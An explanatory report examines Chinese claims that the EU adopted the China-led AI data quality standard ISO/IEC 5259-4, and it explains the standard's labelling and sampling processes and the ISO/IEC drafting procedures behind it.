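# The China-led AI data quality standard ISO/IEC 5259-4 and its adoption in Europe

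## What did China announce in November 2026?

ISO/IEC 5259-4 is an international standard that describes a process for planning, checking and improving the data an organisation uses to train and test AI systems. ISO and IEC, two Geneva organisations whose members are national standards bodies, published it in July 2024 as the fourth part of a series on data quality for analytics and machine learning.

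On 24 November 2026, a Chinese official told a press conference that China had led the drafting of ISO/IEC 5259-4 and that EU bodies had adopted it. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, did adopt the text unchanged in May 2025. But they are not part of the EU, and their approval did not by itself give the standard any force under the EU's AI Act.

The host of the press conference was the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), the agency that oversees China's national standards. Its theme was how Chinese AI companies that sell abroad can cope with foreign rules. Sun Wei, deputy head of SAMR's department of standards innovation, supplied the numbers. As Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) has it, China has led work on 78 international AI standards, 29 of them general and 49 for particular sectors such as smart cities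 and manufacturing. (Confusingly, SAMR also has a plan to translate 78 of China's own national AI standards into 12 languages. Those are different documents.)

The remark about Europe came from a different speaker, Fan Kefeng, vice president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a research institute under the industry ministry. CESI had proposed the data quality standard together with the speech-technology company iFLYTEK. Many reports did not distinguish between the two speakers, but 科普中国's *我国牵头研制 29 项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (2026), an article from a Chinese popular-science service, attributes the counts to Sun and the European claim to Fan. It also gives the standard's number, ISO/IEC 5259-4:2024. Fan was therefore describing the success of his own institute's project. He may be right, and CESI probably knows better than SAMR where the standard has been adopted since 2024, but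 his connection to the project is a reason to seek European accounts as well.

The claim would matter to Chinese companies because, as Sun conceded, they still have a good deal of trouble with compliance certification abroad, where laws and technical standards differ from country to country. If European assessors accepted a data process that Chinese experts had drafted, and that Chinese firms perhaps already follow, it would ease one of those difficulties.

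### How the wording changed

The Beijing News (新京报) quoted Fan directly in *市场监管总局：我国牵头制定的人工智能数据质量国际标准被欧盟采纳* (2026), which relayed a report by the state broadcaster, CCTV. Fan said, in translation, that "relevant EU bodies" had adopted the standard and that it had become "an important technical reference" for AI compliance assessment in the EU. He added that this marked an important role for China in making international data governance rules.

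The sentence about adoption is worded fairly cautiously. It refers to "relevant bodies" without naming them, and an assessor may consult or ignore a technical reference.

The headline over the same report is less careful, and amounts to "SAMR: EU adopts China-led international standard on AI data quality". It replaces the relevant bodies with the EU and attributes the institute's claim to the regulator. 每经网 (2026), the website of the National Business Daily, published the identical headline within the same minute, but its text covers only the translation of Chinese national standards and contains nothing to support the headline, not even Fan's sentence.

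Two days later a second government agency, the National Data Administration, which is in charge of China's data policy, gave CCTV its own account, which 第一财经 reported in *中国牵头制定！这一国际标准成30余个欧洲国家重要技术参考* (2026). The agency said that "relevant European bodies" had adopted the standard and that it had become an important technical reference for AI compliance assessment in more than 30 European countries. It expected people to use the standard when they collect training data, label it (attach to each item the answer that a model is to learn) and judge its quality.

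"European" describes CEN and CENELEC more accurately than Fan's wording does. The number also matches their membership, since the two organisations have members in 34 countries and the EU has only 27 member states. But the part about compliance is weaker than in Fan's version, because the 34 include Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom, which are not EU member states and do not have the EU's AI law as their own. A standard can be on sale in all 34 countries without affecting how their authorities assess AI. The agency appears to have treated the number of countries where the document is available as the number where it matters for compliance.

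The National Data Administration also credited the work differently, saying that China's national committee for data standards drew up the international standard under the agency's guidance. That is a larger claim than saying Chinese experts led the work, and Fan had not mentioned the committee in the remarks CCTV carried.

The strongest wording came from People's Daily (人民日报), the Communist Party's main newspaper. Its 27 November article, *我国已牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (2026), stated that the EU had adopted the standard as "an important basis" for AI compliance assessment. Fan had used the word *cankao*, a reference to consult, but the newspaper used *yiju*, the grounds for a decision. A company assessed on the basis of the standard has to meet it to pass, while an assessor who only consults it as a reference may apply a different test. People's Daily also wrote that the standard "effectively solves"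 the problem of controlling data over its whole life cycle. That is a large claim for a document Fan described as a basic methods standard that sets out a process and technical requirements.

The People's Daily reporter attributes the information in the sentence to SAMR in general, without naming a speaker. It may come from a written handout, or an editor may have shortened Fan's remark. 中国航空报 (2026), the China Aviation News, reprinted the sentence under the same title on 1 December, a week after the event.

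Not every report inflated the claim. Also on 1 December, the legal news site 法治网 reposted a long feature from the overseas edition of People's Daily, *中国牵头的AI标准，海外用起来了吗？* ("Are China-led AI standards being used abroad?", 2026). It keeps Fan's original wording, including "relevant EU bodies" and "technical reference". The same newspaper group had printed "basis" instead of "reference" a few days earlier, on 27 November. This looks more like loose editing than a coordinated campaign to inflate the claim, although all the loose versions overstate it.

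Xinhua's English report does not mention the European adoption. Neither does its Chinese dispatch, *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (王, 2026), nor *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (界面, 2026), a piece by the news outlet Jiemian that quotes Sun on the nearly 400 Chinese experts registered in ISO and IEC work on AI. Little can be concluded from these omissions, because news agencies cut for length and the proposed standard on the risks of generative AI, which SAMR presented as the first of its kind in the world, was more newsworthy.

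None of these reports gives checkable details such as which European bodies acted, on what date, or under what document number. Several searches found no transcript from SAMR, so this account of Fan's remarks relies on press reports. A news search also found no comment from the European Commission, CEN or CENELEC. That absence is less significant than it may seem, because standards bodies routinely approve documents and rarely announce each one to the press. Their catalogues are a better place to look.

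### Standards and the bodies that write them

A standard is a document that sets out a common way of doing something, agreed by people who know the subject. It may specify the dimensions of a sheet of paper, how to test a helmet or, as with ISO/IEC 5259-4, the steps an organisation takes to manage its data. Standards are voluntary by default, and the organisations that publish them cannot fine anyone for ignoring them. Companies follow them because customers ask for it, because a contract requires it, or because a recognised method is easier to justify than one of their own. A standard has legal force only if a law, a regulator or a contract gives it some, and the terms determine how much.

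The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers most subjects, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical and electronic ones. Computing falls between the two, so they share a committee for it, which has an AI subcommittee called SC 42. Experts from many countries draft the texts and the national bodies vote on them, so an international standard is never the work of one country alone, even if one country proposed it and supplied its editor. ISO and IEC have made AI a priority. In December 2025, they and the International Telecommunication Union issued a joint statement on developing AI with the help of international standards, at a meeting in Seoul with participants from 65 countries (ISO, *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit*, 2025).

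CEN and CENELEC divide the work in Europe in much the same way, with CENELEC taking the electrical side. They are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, and their joint committee for AI is JTC 21. People often mistake them for EU agencies because the European Commission asks them to write standards in support of EU laws and helps pay for the work. But the national standards bodies vote in CEN, and the EU itself does not. The overseas-edition feature in People's Daily says that China holds a dialogue with the European committee for AI standards, presumably JTC 21, on regulation, testing and standardisation methods, but such a dialogue does not amount to adoption.

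The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts its strictest product requirements on high-risk AI systems, meaning systems in uses that the Act lists as risky, such as hiring or medical devices. Before such a system goes on the EU market, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets those requirements. Depending on the kind of system, either the provider or an outside body carries out the assessment.

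Fan used the phrase *hegui pinggu*, "compliance assessment", which is vaguer than "conformity assessment" and could equally cover a company's internal review of its own practices. The Chinese term for the formal procedure of conformity assessment is *hege pingding*, which appears in the same People's Daily feature in the name of a Chinese-Russian working group on AI. Perhaps Fan was only speaking loosely to journalists. However, his statement is much easier to defend on the vaguer reading, since any company is free to use any standard as a reference when it reviews itself.

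His institute certainly knew that standards were being written for the Act. CESI slides published in September 2025 by SESEC (2025), the office of a European standards expert seconded to China, show the Act passing through phases of lawmaking, standardisation and certification. They give the end of 2025 as the completion date for the Act's standards. When the slides were published, ISO/IEC 5259-4 had been available for more than a year.

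The word "adopted" is confusing largely because the same text can be an international, European and national standard. ISO/IEC 5259-4 started as a voluntary international standard, agreed by national bodies through ISO and IEC. When CEN or CENELEC approves such a text, it becomes a European Standard (EN), and every member body, including those of Germany and France, must then publish it as a national standard. This obligation applies only to the standards bodies, so companies can still choose whether to use the standard.

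A harmonised standard is a European Standard that CEN or CENELEC has written at the Commission's request to support a particular EU law. Once a reference to the standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must start from the assumption that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Many European Standards are not harmonised because the Commission did not request them to support a law.

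"Adopted in Europe" is a fair description of an international standard that has become a European one. "Adopted by the EU as a basis for compliance assessment" suggests a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal. Fan's sentence claimed more than the first phrase and less than the second, but a listener who did not know the difference could easily have taken it to mean the second.

The announcement's two main claims are that China led the standard and that the EU adopted it. The first depends on who proposed the standard, who edited it and how much influence the other countries in SC 42 had over the text. The second depends on what CEN and CENELEC approved and whether that approval helps a company show that its AI system meets the Act.

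## What does the standard ask an organisation to do?

ISO/IEC 5259-4, titled "Data quality process framework", is 28 pages long. It covers data used to train and test AI systems, as well as data for analytics, which here means statistical analysis more generally. It describes the order in which to carry out data quality work and leaves the organisation to decide how good the data must be.

ISO sells the full text, but the opening pages are free. The copy circulated by Slovenia's standards institute (ISO/IEC, 2025) includes the introduction, the scope, the definitions, all of clause 5 (principles) and the first lines of clause 6 (the framework). For the rest, only the clause headings and page numbers in the contents list are public. A marked-up final draft from March 2024 (ISO/IEC, 2024) goes a few lines further into clause 6. Its scope, definitions and principles match the published edition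 almost word for word, and the main change is that the published introduction no longer lists the other parts of ISO/IEC 5259. The extra lines in the draft are therefore probably in the published standard too.

### The rest of the series

Part 4 takes its vocabulary from Part 1, where ISO/IEC (2025) define data quality as the data meeting the organisation's own requirements for a specified context. The same CVs could be good data for a model that sorts applications by profession and bad data for one that selects candidates for interview. The definition also allows a firm that sets low requirements for its data to report truthfully that their quality is high.

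Part 2 supplies the measures. Its final draft (ISO/IEC, 2024) lists 23 data quality characteristics. Fourteen, such as accuracy and completeness, come from an older general standard, ISO/IEC 25012. The other nine, including balance, diversity and representativeness, were added. Part 3 covers management, with headings on staff competence, resources, documentation and audits. Part 5 is for boards and senior managers. According to its sales page (ISO/IEC, 2025), it covers the "why" and the "who" of data quality, while Parts 3 and 4 deal with management and operations. A sixth part, a technical report, covers ways to visualise the results.

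Parts 1, 3 and 4 came out in July 2024, when Part 2 was still a final draft out for a vote, so organisations could at first buy the process in Part 4 but not the finished measures in Part 2. Part 4 does not strictly depend on those measures, and an organisation can follow it using its own. Part 1 is the only part of the series among Part 4's normative references, the documents needed to apply it.

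### "Should" and "shall"

The ISO and IEC drafting rules give a few verbs fixed meanings. "Shall" marks a requirement, which an organisation must meet to claim that it conforms to the standard. "Should" marks a recommendation, which an organisation may depart from if it has a reason. "Can" marks a possibility.

The public pages of Part 4 contain recommendations and possibilities. The scope offers "guidance". Clause 5 states that organisations "should define and document" their principles, and clause 6 states that the results of the framework "can include" a plan and a strategy, among other things. In these pages, the word "shall" appears only in the foreword, in a disclaimer about patents.

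The requirements are in Part 3. ISO/IEC (2025) give its scope as specifying requirements for managing data quality without defining a detailed process, and the introduction to Part 4 presents that part's framework as a way to fulfil them. A company that wants a certificate will look to Part 3 first, because an auditor needs requirements that a company can fail to meet, and recommendations worded with "should" are a poor basis for failing one. The testing and certification company SGS sells this certification, and its *ISO/IEC 5259-3 Certification* describes the service in terms of the requirements in Part 3.

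It is safest to treat Part 4 as guidance that may contain a few requirements. The scope of Part 3 mentions requirements but the scope of Part 4 does not, and an editor would be unlikely to leave them out if they made up much of the text. However, the scope of Part 5, on the sales page of ISO/IEC (2025), refers to "process requirements" according to Part 4, and Fan Kefeng spoke in November of the standard's "technical requirements". The wording in Part 5 may be loose, or some of Part 4's paywalled clauses may contain a "shall".

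### Principles

Clause 5 recommends that the organisation write its own set of principles, and lists eight aspects to take into account.

Several of the standard's provisions are what one would expect. The data should suit the task. The organisation should choose the characteristics that matter to it, set targets, measure the data against them, check at each stage that the work is on course, and document its progress. It should also align its data process with its existing rules on security, privacy, fairness and ethics, so an organisation with weak rules on fairness gets little help from this clause.

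Another aspect is correctness and robustness under testing. Here the standard names adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke errors. Suppose a firm is training a model to sort job applications and pays people to label 10,000 CVs "invite" or "reject". An adversarial tester might slip in pairs of CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name, to see whether the labellers treat them alike. The tester might also add a CV that contains the right keywords and little else. Ordinary checks could miss labelling errors on such CVs, because they are rare in a random sample.

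The list also includes the health and well-being of annotators and other people who carry out the process. Annotators label or mark up data, and some spend their days looking at violent or sexual material so that a model can learn to filter it. This is a welcome inclusion in a technical standard, but it is very general, since clause 5 sets no limit on hours or exposure and does not mention pay. Any further detail must be in the paid clauses, and no heading in the contents list refers to it.

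### The framework

Clause 6 turns the principles into four activities: planning, evaluation, improvement and process validation. Only their headings are public, so the details here have to come from the CV firm.

In planning, the firm would write down what the model is for, what a correct label is, and how many wrong labels it will tolerate. In evaluation, it would measure the labels against that target. Improvement might mean relabelling the CVs that failed, or finding more CVs from underrepresented professions. Validation concerns the process rather than the data. If the checkers approved a batch and a recruiter later found it full of errors, the firm would need to fix its method of checking as well as the labels.

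The final draft lists what the framework can produce, including a strategy, a plan, requirements with their measures and targets, working records such as measurement results and failure reports, and advice on improving the process itself. The last item is approval to use the data in the project. This is perhaps the most useful, because it implies that somebody has to decide whether the data can be used, and that an auditor can later ask who made the decision.

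The standard's sections on evaluation, improvement and validation together take up about a page. Its contents list shows all three starting on page 6 and the next heading on page 7.

### The data life cycle

Clause 7, the longest at about ten pages, applies the framework to machine learning and covers six stages that data goes through. Only its headings are public, although the introduction says the processes map onto the life-cycle model in Part 1.

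The first stage is data requirements, where the CV firm would decide what data it needs, such as applications from every profession it recruits for. Next, in data planning, it decides who will collect what and when, and in data acquisition it collects the data. Data preparation turns the raw data into a form a model can learn from. In data provisioning, the firm gives the finished dataset to the people who train the model. In the last stage, data decommissioning, it deletes the data or takes them out of use.

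Preparation takes up more than half of the clause. It has headings for composing the dataset, labelling, annotation, assessing quality, improving quality, de-identification (removing what would identify a person) and encoding (putting the data in a form that software can process). De-identification would be a problem for the CV firm. Removing names and photographs gives labellers less chance to discriminate, but it also makes it harder for a checker to see whether they discriminated anyway, based on clues such as a women's college or a gap for parental leave.

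By contrast, provisioning and decommissioning share a single page.

### Labelling

Part 4 gives data labelling its own clause. According to the introduction, supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that come with the right answer, needs large amounts of labelled data. An industry now supplies this data, and the introduction describes its market as mature enough to justify international standards, for the benefit of both the companies that sell labelling and their customers. The seven terms that Part 4 defines for itself include "outsourcing" and three ways of marking up images (bounding box, segmentation and key-point). This suggests that the drafters had commercial image labelling very much in mind, though nothing in the scope limits the clause to it.

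Clause 8 has headings for labelling principles, labelling methods and a process in eight parts. The names of the parts below come from the contents list, and the CV details are again an illustration.

1. Labelling specifications. The firm writes instructions that say what deserves an "invite" and how to treat borderline cases, such as a good candidate with a two-year gap.
2. Participant roles. Somebody labels, somebody checks, and somebody settles disputes.
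3. Tools or platforms. The labellers need software that shows the CV and records the answer.
4. Task establishment. The firm divides the 10,000 CVs into pieces of work.
5. Task assignment. It decides who gets which piece, and may give some CVs to two people in order to compare their answers.
6. Process control. A supervisor watches the work as it goes on, looking for a labeller who is suspiciously fast or who rejects everyone.
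7. Result quality checking. A checker examines finished labels.
8. Result revision. Labellers correct what the checker found.

A competent labelling company already does most of this, and writing it down is mainly useful for contracts, because a customer can ask a supplier to follow clause 8 and both will know which steps that means. The specification probably matters most for quality, because every later step measures the labels against it. If the instructions are to reject anyone over 50, a careful labeller will do so, a careful checker will approve the labels, and the report will show excellent results.

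### Who does what

Clause 9 lists six roles in one page: data planner, data originator, data collector, data engineer, data holder and data user. Part 1 defines three of them. The originator is the party that created the data and may have rights in them. The holder has the legal control to authorise others to process the data, and the user is a party with that authorisation.

The originator of a CV is normally the applicant, who wrote it. The originator of a reference letter is the former employer who wrote it, and the applicant is its subject. Part 4 notes that the originator and the subject can be different people and that both can have rights. The recruiting firm would be the holder. A labelling contractor would be a user and needs the firm's permission for what it does with the data. The public text does not define the planner, collector or engineer, but the names suggest the people who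 design, gather and prepare the dataset.

Part 4's list of six roles can help with a common complaint about how responsibility for data is divided. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners in nine organisations about how they judge their data. Some described teams that were each responsible for a data source, a model or a check, while nobody was responsible for the whole chain, so a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct. To assign these roles, a firm would at least have to write down who is responsible for each stage. None of the role names suggests responsibility for the whole chain, however, and a firm would probably have to go to Part 5 for that.

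### Other kinds of learning

Labelling matters less, or in a different way, outside supervised learning. In semi-supervised learning, a model learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Clause 10 covers the same six stages for this case in a little over a page, so it can only add remarks to clause 7. A mistake in a small labelled set can spread further, because the model uses the labelled examples to interpret the unlabelled ones.

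In reinforcement learning, a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, and training generates much of the data. Clause 11 therefore has a heading for data recording under preparation, but none for labelling. For analytics, clause 12 replaces labelling with loading and storing data, then cleaning, transforming and aggregating them. Unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in unlabelled data, is covered in two short subclauses of clause 7 rather than in its own clause.

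The contents list has no heading for synthetic data (data generated by a model or simulation). It may come up under data improvement, where the draft mentions "augmentation". People who build AI systems now worry about it a good deal. Participants in interviews by Gopinath and colleagues treated whether data came from the world or from a model as a quality issue in itself. One pointed out that synthetic examples made from a few real ones cluster around them, so the dataset grows but still lacks the difficult boundary cases.

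### How to measure quality

Part 4 tells an organisation when to measure, and Part 2 offers ways of doing it. Most of the measures have one simple form, which Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, write as

$$X = \frac{A}{B}$$

Here B is the number of elements to which a requirement applies, and A is the number of those that meet it. A score of 1 is usually perfect. (For measures with names like "risk of inaccuracy" the best score is 0, which must have caught somebody out by now.) Three of the measures, with invented numbers for the CV firm, are:

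- Record completeness: records with no empty field, divided by all records. If 9,400 of the 10,000 CVs have every field filled in, X = 0.94.
- Syntactic data accuracy: items whose value has a valid form, divided by all items that need one. If the only permitted labels are "invite" and "reject", and ten labels contain something else, X = 9,990/10,000 = 0.999.
- Semantic data accuracy: items whose value is actually true, divided by all items that should be. If a checker examines 200 labels and finds 7 wrong, X = 193/200 = 0.965 for that sample.

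Software can compute the first from the data alone, but it needs a list of valid values for the second. Semantic accuracy is much harder to measure because it requires knowing the right answer, which the formula doesn't provide. Jung and colleagues make this objection to the ISO measures in general. They argue that the standards define what to count but not how to decide whether an item counts, and that this is why organisations hardly use them.

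The difference matters a great deal for labels. When a tired labeller marks a good candidate "reject", the label is a valid value but the wrong one. In one experiment, Jung and colleagues took a table of 1,000 hospital records and replaced half the values in each of 14 text columns with other values from the same column. Syntactic accuracy fell by only 0.004, so a firm that measured nothing else would have concluded that its data were fine. Semantic accuracy, as judged by a large language model, fell by 0.567.

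### Checking a batch of 10,000 CVs

To find out how many labels are wrong, the CV firm needs a person to check them. At three minutes each, checking all 10,000 would take 500 hours, so the firm draws 200 at random and has an experienced recruiter judge them, which takes ten hours. It accepts the batch if at most 7 of the 200 labels are wrong, and otherwise sends it back for revision.

Whether a batch passes depends partly on luck. If a share p of all the labels is wrong, the probability of finding at most 7 errors is very nearly

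$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=0}^{7} \binom{200}{k} p^k (1-p)^{200-k}$$

This is the binomial formula, which treats the 200 draws as independent. The firm would not check the same CV twice, so the draws are not fully independent, but with a batch this large the correction is less than one percentage point.

| True error rate | Wrong labels in the batch | Chance that the batch passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 150 | 99% |
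| 2.5% | 250 | 87% |
| 3.5% | 350 | 60% |
| 5% | 500 | 21% |
| 7% | 700 | 3% |

The plan accepts nearly all good batches and a fair share of mediocre ones. A batch with 500 wrong labels passes about one time in five. If the recruiter finds exactly 7 errors, the best estimate of the error rate is 3.5%, but a rate as high as about 6.5% would be hard to rule out at the usual 95% confidence level.

The firm could be stricter and accept a batch only if it found at most 4 errors. A batch with a 5% error rate would then pass less than 3% of the time. But the firm would also send back nearly one in five batches with a 1.5% error rate, and pay for relabelling that they hardly needed. To catch more bad batches without rejecting more good ones, it would have to check more CVs from each batch.

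The numbers 200 and 7 come from ISO 2859-1, a standard for sampling inspection that factories have used for decades on things like screws. For a lot of 3,201 to 10,000 items at the ordinary level of inspection, its tables give a sample of 200. With an acceptance quality limit (AQL) of 1.5%, the lot passes if the sample has no more than 7 defects.

In a later part of the same series of standards, ISO (2002) explain the AQL as the worst average error rate that is tolerable over a continuing series of lots. As the table above shows, it does not guarantee that at most 1.5% of the items in a batch are bad. The inspection rules assume that lots keep coming. If two out of five consecutive lots fail, the inspector switches to a tighter plan, which at this sample size allows only 5 defects and would pass a batch with a 5% error rate about 6% of the time. A firm that labels only one batch of CVs never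 benefits from that rule. ISO also describe these plans as practical rules for agreements between two parties, such as a customer and a supplier. They therefore suit a firm that buys labels from a contractor much better than one that wants to prove to an outsider that its labels reach a stated level of accuracy.

Part 4 almost certainly does not prescribe this plan or any other threshold, though the evidence is indirect. Clause 4 lists the abbreviation AQL, so the term must appear somewhere in the text, most likely in the material on checking labelling results. DIN, the German standards body, lists ISO 2859-1 among the documents Part 4 cites, but clause 2 does not include it in the normative references, so a user can apply Part 4 without it. The text may well give a sampling plan as an example. Clause 5 leaves the targets to the organisation, and so does Part 2, which allows acceptance criteria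 to be numbers or descriptions.

Even a sensible threshold can miss the errors that matter most. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 CVs are from applicants over 55, and that the batch has an error rate of 1.5%, with all 150 wrong labels in that group. Then 30% of the labels for older applicants are wrong. The batch still passes 99% of the time, because a random sample of 200 contains only about ten of these CVs and about three errors. A separate sample of 200 from the older applicants alone would contain around 60 errors. The public text of Part 4 does not call for a separate sample, although the aspects of fairness and suitability for the task in clause 5 would be a good reason to draw one. Article 10 of the AI Act, the EU's rule on training data, is also meant to prevent this sort of concentrated error.

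A large language model could in principle check every label instead of a sample. In tests by Jung and colleagues, each additional record took about 30 milliseconds, so 10,000 records would take about five minutes, though those records were taxi trips, which are shorter than CVs. An engineer told Gopinath and colleagues that a team working on driving data had trained a model on its labels and then used it to flag labels that looked wrong. This found errors on a scale that no human review could match. But the researchers worry that such a model overlooks whatever the labels consistently get wrong, because it learned from the same kind of labels. A bias against older applicants could be such an error, so the CV firm would still need the recruiter.

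### Does the standard control data across the life cycle?

People's Daily wrote that the standard "effectively solves" the problem of controlling data over its whole life cycle. The part about the life cycle has some basis, because the standard's headings run from requirements to decommissioning, and do so again for semi-supervised learning, reinforcement learning and analytics. No major stage of preparing training data seems to be missing.

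Part 4, however, covers the beginning and end of the data life cycle thinly. In Part 1 the life cycle begins with the first idea, and Part 3 has a stage for it, called data motivation and conceptualisation. The stages in Part 4 begin later, with requirements. Decommissioning gets only part of a page, which is little space for problems as difficult as what to do with a model already trained on data the firm must now delete.

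The standard also covers only data for training and evaluation, which leaves out much of what a system takes in once it is in use. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, retrieve documents and keep notes for later use, and these can be faulty too. One participant interviewed by Gopinath and colleagues described a coding agent that behaved strangely until somebody cleared its corrupted memory. The training data was not the cause, so a process for managing training data would not have caught the problem. Only three of the 16 participants discussed agent memory in depth, so the interviews do not show how common such problems are.

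"Solves" is the weaker half of the claim. A firm can follow the framework's recommendations to set a target and check it, yet still choose a poor target or fail to notice that the errors are all in one group of applicants. Showing that the framework works in practice would require evidence that organisations that followed it ended up with better data or models than similar organisations that did not.

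### Evidence from practice

A search found no published trial, or even a detailed case study with numbers, of an organisation that applied the ISO/IEC 5259 series. The claim of effectiveness therefore appears to have no published support. This is not strong evidence against the series, because its oldest parts are less than two and a half years old.

The closest work concerns the older general standards that Part 2 builds on. Jung and colleagues cite a study by Gualo and others, who tried an assessment process based on ISO/IEC 25012 and 25024 in three organisations. They concluded that assessment and certification had benefited the organisations. The most time-consuming step was working out the business rules, the specific conditions each item of data had to satisfy. That fits the criticism that the standards leave the hardest part to the user. The study covered only three organisations and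 had no comparison group, so its findings are encouraging at best.

Other recent research looks at what practitioners do. Gopinath and colleagues interviewed 16 people about practice in general between April and June 2026, nine of whom worked on cars or other safety-critical systems. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026) is an interview study on data quality under EU rules, with participants from fields including banking, health and transport. *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (2026) is a European survey on the same subject. Studies like these can show where people struggle, but not whether Part 4 would help.

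Jung and colleagues did test the measures, and wrote software to calculate 20 of them from the two standards. Besides the hospital records, they used a synthetic dataset of 745,380 patient records, from which a model predicted who would suffer a fall. They damaged the data in realistic ways, for example by leaving out nursing assessments or shifting ages by a century, until half the cells in the affected columns were wrong. The model's ability to rank patients by risk dropped from 0.879 to 0.776, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Five of the measures clearly fell along with it, which is good evidence that they detect damage that makes predictions worse.

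Not all the measures were so useful. Every record in that dataset already had something missing, so record completeness was 0 before the researchers damaged the data and stayed at 0 afterwards. In the hospital data, one measure improved as the data got worse, because it counts repeated values as defects and every typing error creates a new, unique value. A person still has to decide which measures make sense for which data. The researchers also damaged only the test records and left the training data clean, so the experiment shows how faulty data affects a finished model. It did not test what happens when a model learns from bad labels, which is the risk that the labelling process in clause 8 is meant to reduce.

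## Who wrote the standard, and in what sense did China lead it?

CESI and iFLYTEK proposed ISO/IEC 5259-4, and Chinese experts led the drafting. They worked in SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI, where China has one vote and the chair and secretariat are American. The standard relies on a definition of data quality from Part 1 of the series, and a South Korean researcher led the drafting of that part. China's claim to have led this one document is therefore reasonably accurate, as long as it doesn't imply control over the standard.

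### The proposal

The best Chinese source on the origin of the text is iFLYTEK's company statement *China's First International Standard for AI Data Quality* (2024), dated 19 August. It confirms the joint proposal and adds that the project was approved in August 2020 and that the standard was the first international one on AI data quality led by China. The headline, however, mentions only iFLYTEK's "participation". By April 2026, iFLYTEK (2026) was describing its part in the standard's release as "a leading role", in an article about its credentials as a founding member of WDO, a data organisation.

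The international records are consistent with the company's dates. According to a history of SC 42's meetings kept by its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42 asked WG 2, its working group on data, in October 2019 to study how to extend an older data quality model, ISO/IEC 25012, to AI. In April 2020 SC 42 agreed to hold votes on three proposals: an overview with terminology, a set of management requirements, and a process framework. These became Parts 1, 3 and 4. An approval of Part 4 in August would fall between that decision and October 2020, when SC 42 approved the project plans for all three parts.

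### From proposal to publication

The ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' joint rulebook, set out the stages.

1. Proposal. Somebody, usually a national standards body, fills in a form with a scope and the name of a proposed editor. The countries that participate in the subcommittee vote, normally over twelve weeks. Two-thirds of those voting have to approve, and in a subcommittee as large as SC 42 at least five have to promise to send experts.
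2. Working draft. Experts in a working group write the text. Countries do not need to vote on it yet.
3. Committee draft. The subcommittee's members send comments, and the working group answers them. The text moves on once there is consensus, meaning that nobody important to the matter keeps up a serious objection. If that is in doubt, a two-thirds majority can settle it.
4. Enquiry draft. The vote now opens to national bodies outside the subcommittee as well, again for twelve weeks. The draft needs the approval of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative.
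5. Final draft. National bodies vote once more under the same two conditions, usually for eight weeks. It is too late for technical changes, and a committee can skip this stage if the enquiry draft passed without needing any.
6. Publication. ISO and IEC correct remaining slips and put the standard on sale.

Part 4 did have a final draft. The marked-up copy from ISO/IEC has two dates on its cover, December 2023 and March 2024. ISO/IEC (2024) published the standard on 15 July 2024, almost four years after the process began.

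The two conditions for an enquiry draft or a final draft are easier to compare as formulas. Let Y and N be the Yes and No votes of participating members, and let the subscript "all" include everyone else who voted:

$$\frac{Y}{Y+N} \ge \frac{2}{3} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{N_{\text{all}}}{Y_{\text{all}}+N_{\text{all}}} \le \frac{1}{4}$$

If only participating members vote, the second condition is harder to meet, so the draft in effect needs 75% support. Abstentions and No votes without a technical reason do not count.

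Leaving out abstentions makes a large difference. In *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* (2024), David Filip, the Irish convenor of SC 42's working group on trustworthiness, told the subcommittee the result of an internal ballot on whether to start the formal vote on a proposal about the risks of generative AI. In that ballot, 23 members were in favour, 6 were against and 11 abstained. He reported 79.3% support, which is 23 out of 29. With the abstentions included, it would have been 57.5%. The same numbers would also get an enquiry draft through, because a draft with 29 votes cast can pass with up to seven No votes.

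China alone could not come close to meeting these thresholds. An archived ISO page shows that SC 42 had 31 participating members and 16 observers in December 2020, a few months after work on Part 4 began. A search found no published vote count for Part 4, so it may have passed unanimously or with several countries against it. Either way, many national bodies other than China's must have voted for it.

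### What editors and convenors decide

Each project has an editor, who usually writes the first draft or assembles it from other people's contributions, suggests replies to comments, and enters the changes the group agreed. This gives the editor influence over the text, because most experts comment on the existing draft and few propose a different structure. But an editor cannot refuse an agreed change, widen the scope or declare the text finished.

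An editor cannot change even the title of a standard without the committee's approval. *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024) includes a formal decision to change "Quality model" to "Quality models" in the name of one standard.

A convenor runs the working group, calling its meetings, judging whether the experts agree, and reporting to the subcommittee. The convenor and the group can hold a proposal back, which may matter more than their ability to advance one. Filip's group planned to recommend votes on five new projects at the October 2024 meeting, but by the end of the week it had put three aside for more work. The subcommittee sent the other two to a ballot, over objections from several countries. The subcommittee also appoints convenors, for three years at a time, and approves changes of scope and deadline.

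While Chinese experts were drafting Part 4, the successive convenors of WG 2, Wo Chang and then David Boyd, were American. So was the chair of SC 42, Wael William Diab. ANSI, the US national standards body, held the secretariat, and its committee manager, Heather Benko, sent out the documents and launched ballots when the subcommittee asked for them.

An episode from October 2024 suggests that the United States could not have stopped a Chinese text it disliked, even with an American convenor and an American secretariat. Boyd's working group recommended a vote on a proposed standard for describing machine learning models, with Wanzhong Ma of China as editor. The United States and the United Kingdom objected and seven countries abstained, but ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 called the vote anyway. The proposal evidently passed, because SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) lists it among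 the international standards under development.

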